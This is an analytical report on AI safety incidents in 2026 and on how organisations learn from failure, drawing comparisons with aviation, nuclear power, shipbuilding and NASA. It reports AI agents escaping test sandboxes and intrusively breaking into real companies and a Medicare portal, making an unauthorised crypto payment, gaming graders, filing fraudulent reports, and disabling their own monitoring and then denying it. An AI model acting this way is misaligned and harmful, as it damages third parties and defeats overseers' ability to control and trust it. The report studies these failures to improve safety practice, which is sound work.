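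If the employees are right, the latest gain in capability has outpaced the protections at both companies, and the published ratings will reflect this late. Their account is weaker evidence than a repeated test, since nobody outside can check what they saw. But it is a reason to give the autumn's stable "low" rating less weight as a forecast, because the employees doubt that new models will resemble the released ones.

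## The incident record of deployed and internal systems

Ratings and staff warnings are judgements about what AI might do, while incident records cover what it has already done. But a failure gets into a record only if someone notices it, reports it and decides that it counts as an incident.

### Public databases

The best-known record is the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) describes as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports. It covers harms and near harms that deployed AI systems cause. The database listed 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before, and 362 in 2025, up another 55%. RockCyber, a security website, takes these totals from the AI Index, an annual report on the field. Until 2022 there were fewer than 100 incidents a year, according to Globaia.

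The database's editors added another 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but many of these happened earlier. Atherton (2026), writing for the database, explains that the delay before an incident is added varies widely and that the editors' own research creates clusters of incidents. This batch included a cluster for Kosovo and several incidents with self-driving vehicles. Our World in Data (2025) notes that totals for past years also keep changing.

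Most of these incidents reveal little about how frontier models behave on their own. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 51% of the database's entries as intentionally caused, and deepfake video generators are the most common type of system involved. Only 2% of the incidents happened before deployment. The cases that most worried AI developers in 2026 happened during testing or internal use, which the database hardly covers.

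The mix of incidents has also changed. The MIT AI Risk Repository found that the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that people caused intentionally has risen every year. This fits the idea that better models reduce some harms and increase others. But the total number of incidents has grown quickly, so accidents may not have become rarer even though their share has fallen.

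The OECD runs a monitor that collects news reports and classifies them automatically. An "incident" means that harm has happened, and a "hazard" means that it plausibly could. The monitor labels the entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* a hazard because "no harm has materialized", although the entry's own summary mentions recent cyber incidents. The label depends on what a news story is mainly about, so label counts partly reflect how journalists cover AI.

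Another study looked for misbehaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts that users shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. According to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, the study found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour, and the rate rose about fivefold in six months. General discussion of AI misbehaviour grew more slowly, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but growing use of AI still could.

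### What developers disclose

Developers have the logs that outsiders need to work out why an agent misbehaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. For now, outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to publish.

Of the 44 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 24 come from public documents, and 21 of those come from Anthropic's system cards: 13 for Mythos Preview, 7 for Opus 4.7 and 1 for Opus 4.6. These counts don't measure how often each model misbehaved, because METR included only incidents that the documents described in enough detail. Anthropic may have written more about the newer model, and a developer that published nothing would add no incidents to the public-document count.

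OpenAI used to treat misalignment mainly as a research question and report it in publications such as system cards, according to the company statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In September 2026 it introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems and published six cases under a new disclosure framework (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October it had published 19.

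These incidents are a small selection. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Anthropic also withholds some cases. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the August risk report, and that the model's review criticized Anthropic's complete redaction of an incident the model rated among the most informative about alignment.

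### Intrusions during cybersecurity tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions that the company found within a day.

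In each case, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Its prompt said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments, had left a connection open. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

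Anthropic told Irregular and the organisations involved on 27 July, three days after finding the intrusions. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

The first search had missed some runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

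Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the same security problems had led to the incidents at other developers, and mentions a similar breach by a Meta model. Irregular told the developers in late July. Google publicly confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and that its testing partner had changed its procedures.

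Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and made several changes, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A new classifier blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, tell the model what it may access, and monitor it as it works.

When Anthropic tested its new protections on the earlier incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A second kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. Anthropic also commissioned an independent investigation from METR.

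### An apparent trend that was partly luck

In July, Anthropic reported that the newest model in the three intrusions was the only one that stopped by itself after recognising a real target. Anthropic saw this as a hopeful sign, consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that it wasn't a controlled comparison.

By September Anthropic had rerun the research model from several points in the incident, and the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier view that the intrusions were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Mythos 5 mostly behaved the same when researchers made it clearer that its environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

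The same three incidents supported an encouraging trend in July and a much less encouraging one six weeks later. Most incidents never get this kind of follow-up, which is a reason to distrust trends drawn from a handful of cases.

### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament.

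OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August while reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's anger at OpenAI's delay, though the government also lost time. The government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

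Most of OpenAI's 19 published cases date from May or June, and the company usually found or disclosed them months later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. A model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet after deciding the money was "effectively abandoned". Another model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. The automated grader for that task marked some of the model's responses correct, so training may have rewarded the behaviour.

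OpenAI responded by cutting off models' access to the live internet during training and testing. It also improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and test traffic.

OpenAI has disclosed some incidents much faster than others. It says it disclosed the Hugging Face breach the day after it began working with Hugging Face on it. But iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI hadn't noticed the attack until well after it was contained. In another case, OpenAI's agents wrote to several websites, including a wiki, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said the industry had no standard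 for disclosing such incidents.

### Eleven months without biological filters

The gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters went unnoticed longer than any of these intrusions. It affected the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so the traffic never appeared in Anthropic's normal reviews.

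Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The gap therefore probably did little harm. But Anthropic released four generations, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, while wrongly believing that a safeguard was working everywhere. When the company assessed its overall risk in February 2026, it didn't consider these platforms.

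### How long failures stay hidden

| Failure | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it told outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing biological filters | May 2025 to April 2026 | By April 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
| Intrusion by early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | By September 2026 |
| Three other Claude intrusions | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
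| Gemini intrusions | May 2026 | Late July 2026 | Publicly on 18 September 2026 |
| Medicare breach | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
| Payment from another person's wallet | 26 June 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| False reports by an OpenAI grader | 6 October 2026 | By 16 October 2026 | By 16 October 2026 |

Most of these failures came to light too late to influence the next model. By the time Anthropic found the January intrusion, two newer generations had replaced Opus 4.6.

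In the last row, an AI model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, and the company found and published the case within ten days. This suggests that OpenAI has become faster at finding incidents, and its wider monitoring may be the reason. But a list made in mid-October can include an October incident only if someone found it quickly. Incidents that take months to find will appear later, so recent incidents always look as if developers caught them fast.

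In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The forum essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes the flattery to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It helped that flattery is easy to notice, that a very large number of people were using the model, and that OpenAI could restore the previous version. An agent working alone on a test has no users to report a problem.

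The essay argues that GPT-4o remained a major contributor to delusions and suicides even after the withdrawal. OpenAI also did not solve the broader problem of rewarding the wrong behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher whom Forlini quotes, thinks automated graders probably rewarded the agents involved in the Hugging Face breach for successful cheating.

### Whether known failures came back

Repeated incidents are evidence of a failure to learn only if the developer knew about the earlier ones. The repeated intrusions through Irregular's environments are therefore mainly evidence of poor detection, since Anthropic didn't discover the open connection until July. Other companies learned quickly from the Hugging Face breach once OpenAI had disclosed it. Anthropic found its own cases within three days, and Irregular said in September that it had fixed all the known problems weeks earlier.

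Recklessness is a clearer case of a known failure coming back. Anthropic had reported it in Mythos Preview in April, yet Mythos 5 showed a more serious form in the software package incident. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe.

In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, but in its experiments more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

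Earlier safety learning may also have made the incidents less severe. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. By spring, the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair.

To see what removing bad tasks from training might have prevented, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is decent evidence that removing such tasks helps, though the benefit is probably smaller than this comparison suggests because the model was trained on a concentrated set of them.

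Anthropic was worse at applying a lesson to a different part of its operations. The missing filters and the open internet connection were similar failures, because in both cases staff wrongly believed that a protection was on. Anthropic had found the missing filters by April, and it spent the spring strengthening its security, including by moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It examined its evaluations only after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

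OpenAI's record is similar. GPT-6 Astra passed the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face breach, but unauthorised actions continued in other forms. The grader's false reports were one example. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent had then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

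On this evidence, developers are good at fixing a specific fault once they know about it, but much less successful at preventing similar faults later.

### Why raw counts can't settle the matter

Developers disclosed far more incidents in 2026 than in any earlier year, but that doesn't show that each new model was more dangerous. People also gave agents much more work, and OpenAI changed its disclosure policy in September. Reporting laws may change the counts again. The searches after July uncovered incidents from as early as January that nobody had noticed, so the first half of 2026 would have looked safer with less searching.

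Few disclosures include the amount of use that produced the incidents. Anthropic's July review is an exception. It found that six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, led to intrusions. But four of the six were repeats of the same test, and the total combines several models, so the figures can't show whether newer models were safer.

This invented example shows what a developer would need to know to compare two generations. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one AI agent.

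| | Older generation | Newer generation | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 60 million | 6 times |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | 3 times |
| Recorded incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 1 | Half |
| Average harm per incident | $50,000 | $200,000 | 4 times |
| Total recorded harm | $1 million | $12 million | 12 times |
| Recorded harm per million agent-hours | $100,000 | $200,000 | 2 times |

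Incidents triple, but use grows sixfold, so the rate per agent-hour halves. However, each incident does four times as much harm, so an hour of the newer agent's work does twice as much harm on average. Anthropic's intrusions suggest that severity can rise, since the company judged them more severe than any behaviour it had reported in its system cards.

Accounting for better detection changes the answer again. Suppose the developer found only 25% of the older generation's incidents but 75% of the newer one's, and that within each generation the missed incidents were as harmful on average as those found. Each generation then had 80 incidents in total. Harm per million agent-hours falls by a third, from $400,000 to about $267,000. Total harm still rises fourfold, from $4 million to $16 million, because people use the newer agent much more.

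The hazard from each generation depends on how much it is used, so the total number of incidents matters more than the number per hour of use. But even an accurate total would mostly reflect ordinary incidents, and catastrophes could be so rare that the record contains none. The known cases are therefore most useful as possible precursors, meaning small failures that share a causal path with a much larger one.

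## What other industries show about learning from failure

Commercial aviation has become safer while growing, as AI developers hope to do. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 22% more departures in the decade to 2025 than in the decade before, but 60% fewer fatal accidents per departure. The total number of fatal accidents therefore fell by about half. From 2021 to 2025, airlines had one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, according to their trade association, IATA (2026).

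### Four generations of jets

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into generations by their technology. The accident rates are ten-year averages.

| Generation | In service from | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and a simple autopilot | 2.45 (about 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 (about 2008) |
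| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

The first two rates come from earlier years, when air travel as a whole was more dangerous. The last two are for the same year, but they don't isolate the effect of design either, because older aircraft often carry cargo (Flight Safety Foundation, *2025 Safety Report*, 2026). Airbus also has an interest in the comparison because its aircraft made 79% of the fourth generation's flights.

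Still, the improvements match the changes in design, which engineers made to prevent known causes of fatal crashes. The rate of fatal crashes in which the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground was 87% lower in the third generation than in the second. The rate of fatal crashes from loss of control in flight was 91% lower in the fourth generation than in the third.

A newer model isn't always safer, though. In Boeing's figures, crashes that killed people and destroyed the aircraft have occurred 0.27 times per million departures for the 737 MAX, compared with 0.08 for the previous family of 737s. The MAX rate is based on only two crashes, but the same flight-control software contributed to both. Bad luck is therefore not a good explanation, even though the older rate would give about a 12% chance of at least two crashes in as many flights. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide after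 the second crash.

Several institutions helped aviation turn accidents into safety improvements. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, so all airlines can learn from one airline's accident. Airlines and crews also report smaller failures. Regulators must certify a design before it carries passengers, and designs then change slowly. Airbus also credits better teamwork in the cockpit, which became standard training in the 1980s, and later systems for managing risk across whole organisations. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. They also have to be maintained. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* reports IATA's concern that delayed investigations are holding back further improvements.

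### Learning from failures and from successes

Wright's law treats all experience alike, but an organisation may learn more from some experiences than from others. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied this in rocket launches, where failures are fairly common and hard to hide. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. It estimated how an organisation's earlier successes and failures affected its chance of a later failure, and how quickly each effect faded.

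Madsen and Desai found that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they still had 89% of the knowledge they had gained from failures, but only 34% of what they had gained from successes. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, though they told the University of Colorado Denver (2010) that it might occur in other settings. If AI companies are similar, they learn little from a long run of uneventful releases.

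These numbers may be less reliable than they look. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the standard statistical method can find learning in random data, and it lists Madsen and Desai among those who used that method. Suppose every launch has the same chance of failing, and we group the launches by how many failures came before them. Each group, except perhaps the last, is a run of successes ending in a failure, because each failure starts a new group with the next launch. The failure therefore always comes after all the successes in its group. With this method, successes appear to make failure more likely and failures appear to make it less likely, although neither has any effect. The method produced a statistically significant result in almost all of 1,000 sets of random data.

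When the same paper applied the method to US liver transplants, hospitals seemed to learn from deaths. A corrected method, applied to about 112,000 transplants, showed no direct evidence of this. When a patient died within a day of surgery, the hospital's next patient was, if anything, more likely to die as well. Madsen and Desai's model differed in some details, so this doesn't refute their findings, but it is a reason not to treat 89% and 34% as reliable constants.

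Failure rates can also fall because the weakest companies drop out, even if the others learn nothing. According to The Space Review, new rocket companies failed on 57% of their second launches with a new rocket and on 33% of their third. Much of this improvement seems to come from companies going out of business after their second launch. An AI developer that discards its worst models benefits from the same selection effect.

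### Near misses that look like successes

AI developers can't wait for a catastrophe to learn from, so they have to learn from near misses, which people tend to be bad at. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one.

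In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. The danger felt smaller to them, even if they hadn't lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A company could therefore have an accurate risk estimate and still take more risk after each near miss.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk after a near miss when they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, but became more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Anthropic at first took the more comforting view of the intrusion that its research model broke off, but reruns then suggested that the model may have stopped by luck.

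Even airlines learn from only some near misses. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of large American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents, but could miss the lessons of others. For example, pilots had used a steep, fast approach without trouble before a Southwest Airlines flight using the same approach crashed through a fence at the end of a runway in Burbank in 2000.

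This is worrying for AI because no kind of AI incident has ever led to a catastrophe. If developers behave like the airlines, they may pay least attention to the near misses that matter most. Developers responded quickly to the Hugging Face breach, but only after a model had broken into a real company.

Staff also have to report near misses to the people who could learn from them. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study of two decades of uncrewed NASA flights, which found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety. A fall in reported near misses could therefore mean that an organisation is becoming less safe.

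### Nuclear accidents became rarer, but not the largest ones

Nuclear engineers also learned from accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for instance, plants got full control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. But the results were less reassuring than in aviation. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each, counting every death as $6 million. Accidents costing at least $20 million became rarer per reactor from the 1970s, dropped markedly after Chernobyl in 1986, and then levelled off at about two or three a year per thousand reactors.

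The typical cost fell as well. Among these costly accidents, the median was $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards. But the largest became more prominent, and Fukushima alone accounts for almost 60% of the cost of all 174. For accidents after 1980, the chance that one costs more than $x$ million is roughly

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{20}\right)^{-0.55}$$

for any $x$ above 20. Under this formula, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare, so the rare, huge accidents do more damage in total than the frequent small ones. The formula even gives an infinite average cost unless there is some upper limit. If Fukushima is the worst possible accident, the expected cost is about $1.5 billion a year, but if an accident ten times as costly is possible, it is about $5.5 billion.

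Wheatley and colleagues also argue that some of the largest accidents are "dragon kings", extreme events that don't follow the pattern of smaller ones. Once a radiation release passes a certain size, failures may set off further failures until nobody can control them.

Some nuclear experts say we can't predict future accidents from past ones, because each reactor is different and the industry changes its designs after every major accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their clients learn too. This reply is fair for a fleet that still consists mostly of second-generation reactors, but it offers little evidence about newer designs.

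The data are a more serious problem. The accident records came partly from English-language press reports, and better reporting of small accidents after 1980 could explain some of the fall in the median. The evidence for dragon kings in radiation releases comes from only 15 events, four of them unusually large. The forecasts also changed when the researchers revised their work. In 2015 they gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. A year later, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), which used 216 events, put that period at 60 to 150 years.

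Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) have since compiled about 900 events in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, with expert review and official sources for more than 90% of them. The database should give a much better picture of small accidents, but it can't add more disasters the size of Fukushima. The finding that very large accidents dominate the total cost is therefore more secure than the claim that they became more likely after 1980.

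### How a falling accident rate can hide growing danger

Safeguards can prevent common failures but leave rare ones that defeat several protections at once. If accidents became one-fifth as common but each was 20 times as likely to turn into a disaster, for example, there would be four times as many disasters.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidents per decade | 100 | 20 |
| Cost of an ordinary accident | $10 million | $10 million |
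| Chance that an accident becomes a $10 billion disaster | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Expected disasters per decade | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Expected cost per decade | $2 billion | $4.2 billion |

The expected loss doubles, but the next decade still has a two-in-three chance of passing without a disaster. In that case, someone who looked only at the record would see an 80% improvement.

Even aviation's excellent data can mislead over a short period. Airbus and Boeing left the June 2025 Air India crash out of their statistics because investigators hadn't yet established its cause. Including it would raise Airbus's figure for the 2025 fatal accident rate only from 0.09 to 0.11 per million flights, but would raise the number of deaths from 83 to 343.

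AI safeguards could have the same effect as those in the table if they stop casual misuse but not a well-funded group. Incidents would then be fewer but more dangerous on average.

### Which advantages AI shares

| What helped aviation learn | Does AI have it? |
| --- | --- |
| Many similar units | Yes, since all copies of a model are identical, but they also share the same flaws |
| Survivable failures | So far, though perhaps not with much more capable models |
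| Stable designs | No |
| Clear causes | Partly, since logs show what a model did but often not why |
| Independent investigation | Rarely, since developers choose most of what outsiders see |

Survivable failures and clear causes are also among the five conditions for learning by deployment, but AI differs most from aviation in how often its designs change. The newest of Airbus's four generations of jets dates from 1988. To be 95% confident that a new kind of jet has no more than 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, airlines would need to fly it about 75 million times without a fatal accident. That would take the whole fourth-generation fleet more than three and a half years at its 2025 level of use. AI developers can collect data much faster, but they replace their best model every few months, so when a problem takes a year to appear, the model that has it is already several generations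 old.

AI also has advantages over aviation. Airlines replace older jets slowly. In 2025, 37 years after the fourth generation of jets entered service, earlier generations still made 41% of flights. But an AI company can correct every copy of a model on its own servers almost at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Researchers can also rerun an AI incident many times from the same starting point, which crash investigators can't do with a human crew.

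Quick corrections don't reach open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A rapid update can also spread a mistake as easily as a fix, as happened when a setting switched off Anthropic's biological filters.

AI can also speed up learning. When Claude Sonnet 5 checked the contractors' messages for misuse, it covered far more than people could have read. AI has been less reliable at other safety research, as shown by GPT-6 Astra's hidden poor work and the unhelpful tests that models designed for METR. For now, AI seems most helpful for finding more examples of known problems. The airlines were already fairly good at learning from familiar problems but had more trouble with unfamiliar ones.

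## Safety knowledge lost when staff leave and teams are dissolved

When safety staff leave an AI company, the test suites, classifiers, monitoring code and written policies they produced stay on its servers. Other safety knowledge tends to stay in people's heads, such as why a team set a risk threshold where it did, which past alarms turned out to be real, which tests nobody trusted, and whom to call when something breaks.

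Safety documents can mislead people who lack the unwritten knowledge behind them. Anthropic's staff, for example, wrongly believed that the company's biological filters covered contractors. Such mistakes can happen without anyone leaving, but turnover makes them more likely because newcomers who read a policy have no particular reason to doubt it.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully put into words. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons design depends on it so heavily that the weapons could, in a sense, be uninvented. If design stopped and the designers trained no successors, anyone who wanted the weapons later would have to reinvent part of the craft.

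Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes attempts to copy the first American bomb, which they describe for a general audience in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, so it can't all be attributed to a lack of tacit knowledge.

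Britain also took longer to build the bomb than the original project had, even though several British scientists had worked on that project. A few experienced people evidently couldn't carry the know-how of the several thousand staff at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

By the 1990s American nuclear weapons designers had simulation programs up to a million lines long, but insisted that these didn't replace human judgement. At most a few dozen fully experienced designers remained. Los Alamos brought back a 67-year-old former head of weapons design to help teach a three-year course for their successors.

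AI safety work probably suffers less from this problem, because much of it is code and data that a successor can reuse. But the successor must still judge whether an odd result is a fault in the test or a warning about the model, and how to make that judgement is what a departing researcher is least likely to have written down.

### How fast organisations forget

The best-known measurements of organizational forgetting come from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, in the Second World War. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that the yards quickly lost knowledge they had gained through production. Cumulative output, the usual measure of experience in a learning curve, therefore greatly overstated how much knowledge a yard retained.

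Researchers disagree about how quickly organisations lose knowledge. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, kingcnut quotes a summary by the physicist César Hidalgo, who puts the original estimate at 15–25% a month and a later one by the economist Peter Thompson at 3–6%. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson concluded that the rate "may well be zero". He compiled new data from the National Archives, which let him control for changes in what the shipyards were building. Without that control, a yard that switches to a more difficult ship can appear to have forgotten how to build the easier one.

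In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard studied production of Lockheed's TriStar airliner and estimated that the company lost about 4% of its experience a month, or nearly 40% a year, which is near the lower end of the estimates. The table shows the effect of each rate if no new experience is added. The last column uses 78 days, the recent average time between Anthropic's model generations.

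| Estimate | Loss per month | Time to lose half | Loss in 78 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberty ships, original estimate, high end | 25% | 2.4 months | 52% |
| Liberty ships, original estimate, low end | 15% | 4.3 months | 34% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson's data, high end | 6% | 11 months | 15% |
| TriStar | 4% | 17 months | 10% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson's data, low end | 3% | 23 months | 8% |
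| Liberty ships, if Thompson's "zero" is right | 0% | never | 0% |

The disagreement greatly affects estimates of how much experience an organisation can retain. An organisation that gains experience at a constant rate can never hold more than four months' worth if it loses 25% of what it has each month, but it can hold almost three years' worth if it loses 3%.

None of these rates should be applied directly to AI safety teams. They measure how efficiently workers build a physical product, and the forgetting is clearest when production slows, which AI development hasn't done.

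It is also doubtful that departures caused the forgetting. Argote and colleagues found no significant contribution from hiring and firing to the shipyards' losses. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, found something similar in a car factory. When a second shift started work on a new model some weeks after the first, its defect rate was about as low as the first shift's had become. The factory had apparently built the lessons into its equipment and procedures, so the new workers didn't have to learn them for themselves.

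Some safety learning can survive staff departures, much as a fix to a factory process does. Once a developer has repaired a faulty training task, it stays repaired whoever works there. Good judgement is less certain to survive, because errors of judgement can take longer to notice. A car with a badly fitted door fails inspection within hours, whereas a badly chosen risk threshold may look fine for years.

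Companies can also lose knowledge when they change their product, even if they keep their staff. Benkard's study found that when Lockheed introduced a different version of the TriStar, experience with one version carried over only partly to the other. AI developers change their product much more often than Lockheed did, so they may lose more knowledge to new models than to resignations.

### Challenger and Columbia

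NASA forgot a lesson it had written down. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986 after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*, there were 87 shuttle missions between the first accident and the second inquiry.

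NASA had known for years about the faults that destroyed Challenger and Columbia. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers first treated seal damage and foam strikes as violations of the design, then decided that the shuttle could tolerate them, and finally counted each harmless case as evidence that it was safe to fly. The Challenger inquiry had explained this and devoted a chapter to the pressure to meet launch schedules. NASA made many of the changes that inquiry recommended, but the Columbia board found that they were "undone over time by management actions". Under government pressure to save money, NASA gave contractors more work and relied more on their judgement while cutting the staff who oversaw them.

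One post-Challenger reform helped to hide the foam problem. NASA had begun labeling problems within its past experience "in-family", so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. It later applied the label to foam strikes, which then got less attention. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the event a lower status than earlier foam strikes and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's last flight.

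Staff departures were only part of NASA's problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that retirements, resignations and transfers alone wouldn't solve it, because replacements would face the same organizational structure and schedule pressure. By the same logic, a company could keep all its safety researchers and still lose what they had learned if they no longer had the time or authority to act on it, and a count of departures would not show that loss.

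### OpenAI's teams since 2024

OpenAI has dissolved or restructured teams responsible for safety or for its mission at least five times since May 2024.

| Date | Change | Where the people and work went | OpenAI's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Dissolved the Superalignment team | One leader joined Anthropic and the other founded a company; most of the rest moved to other research teams | It was integrating the work more deeply across its research |
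| October 2024 | Dissolved the AGI Readiness team | Its leader left to work on policy; the others moved to other teams | It supported the leader's decision to do research outside the industry |
| February 2026 | Disbanded the Mission Alignment team | Its leader became chief futurist; the others, about half a dozen people, moved to other teams | This was routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company |
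| July 2026 | Put safety and research under one executive | The head of safety systems left; a deputy took over temporarily | It announced the new structure in a staff memo |
| Late July 2026 | Divided up the Preparedness team's work | Senior staff in existing teams took over each subject | It denies having disbanded the team |

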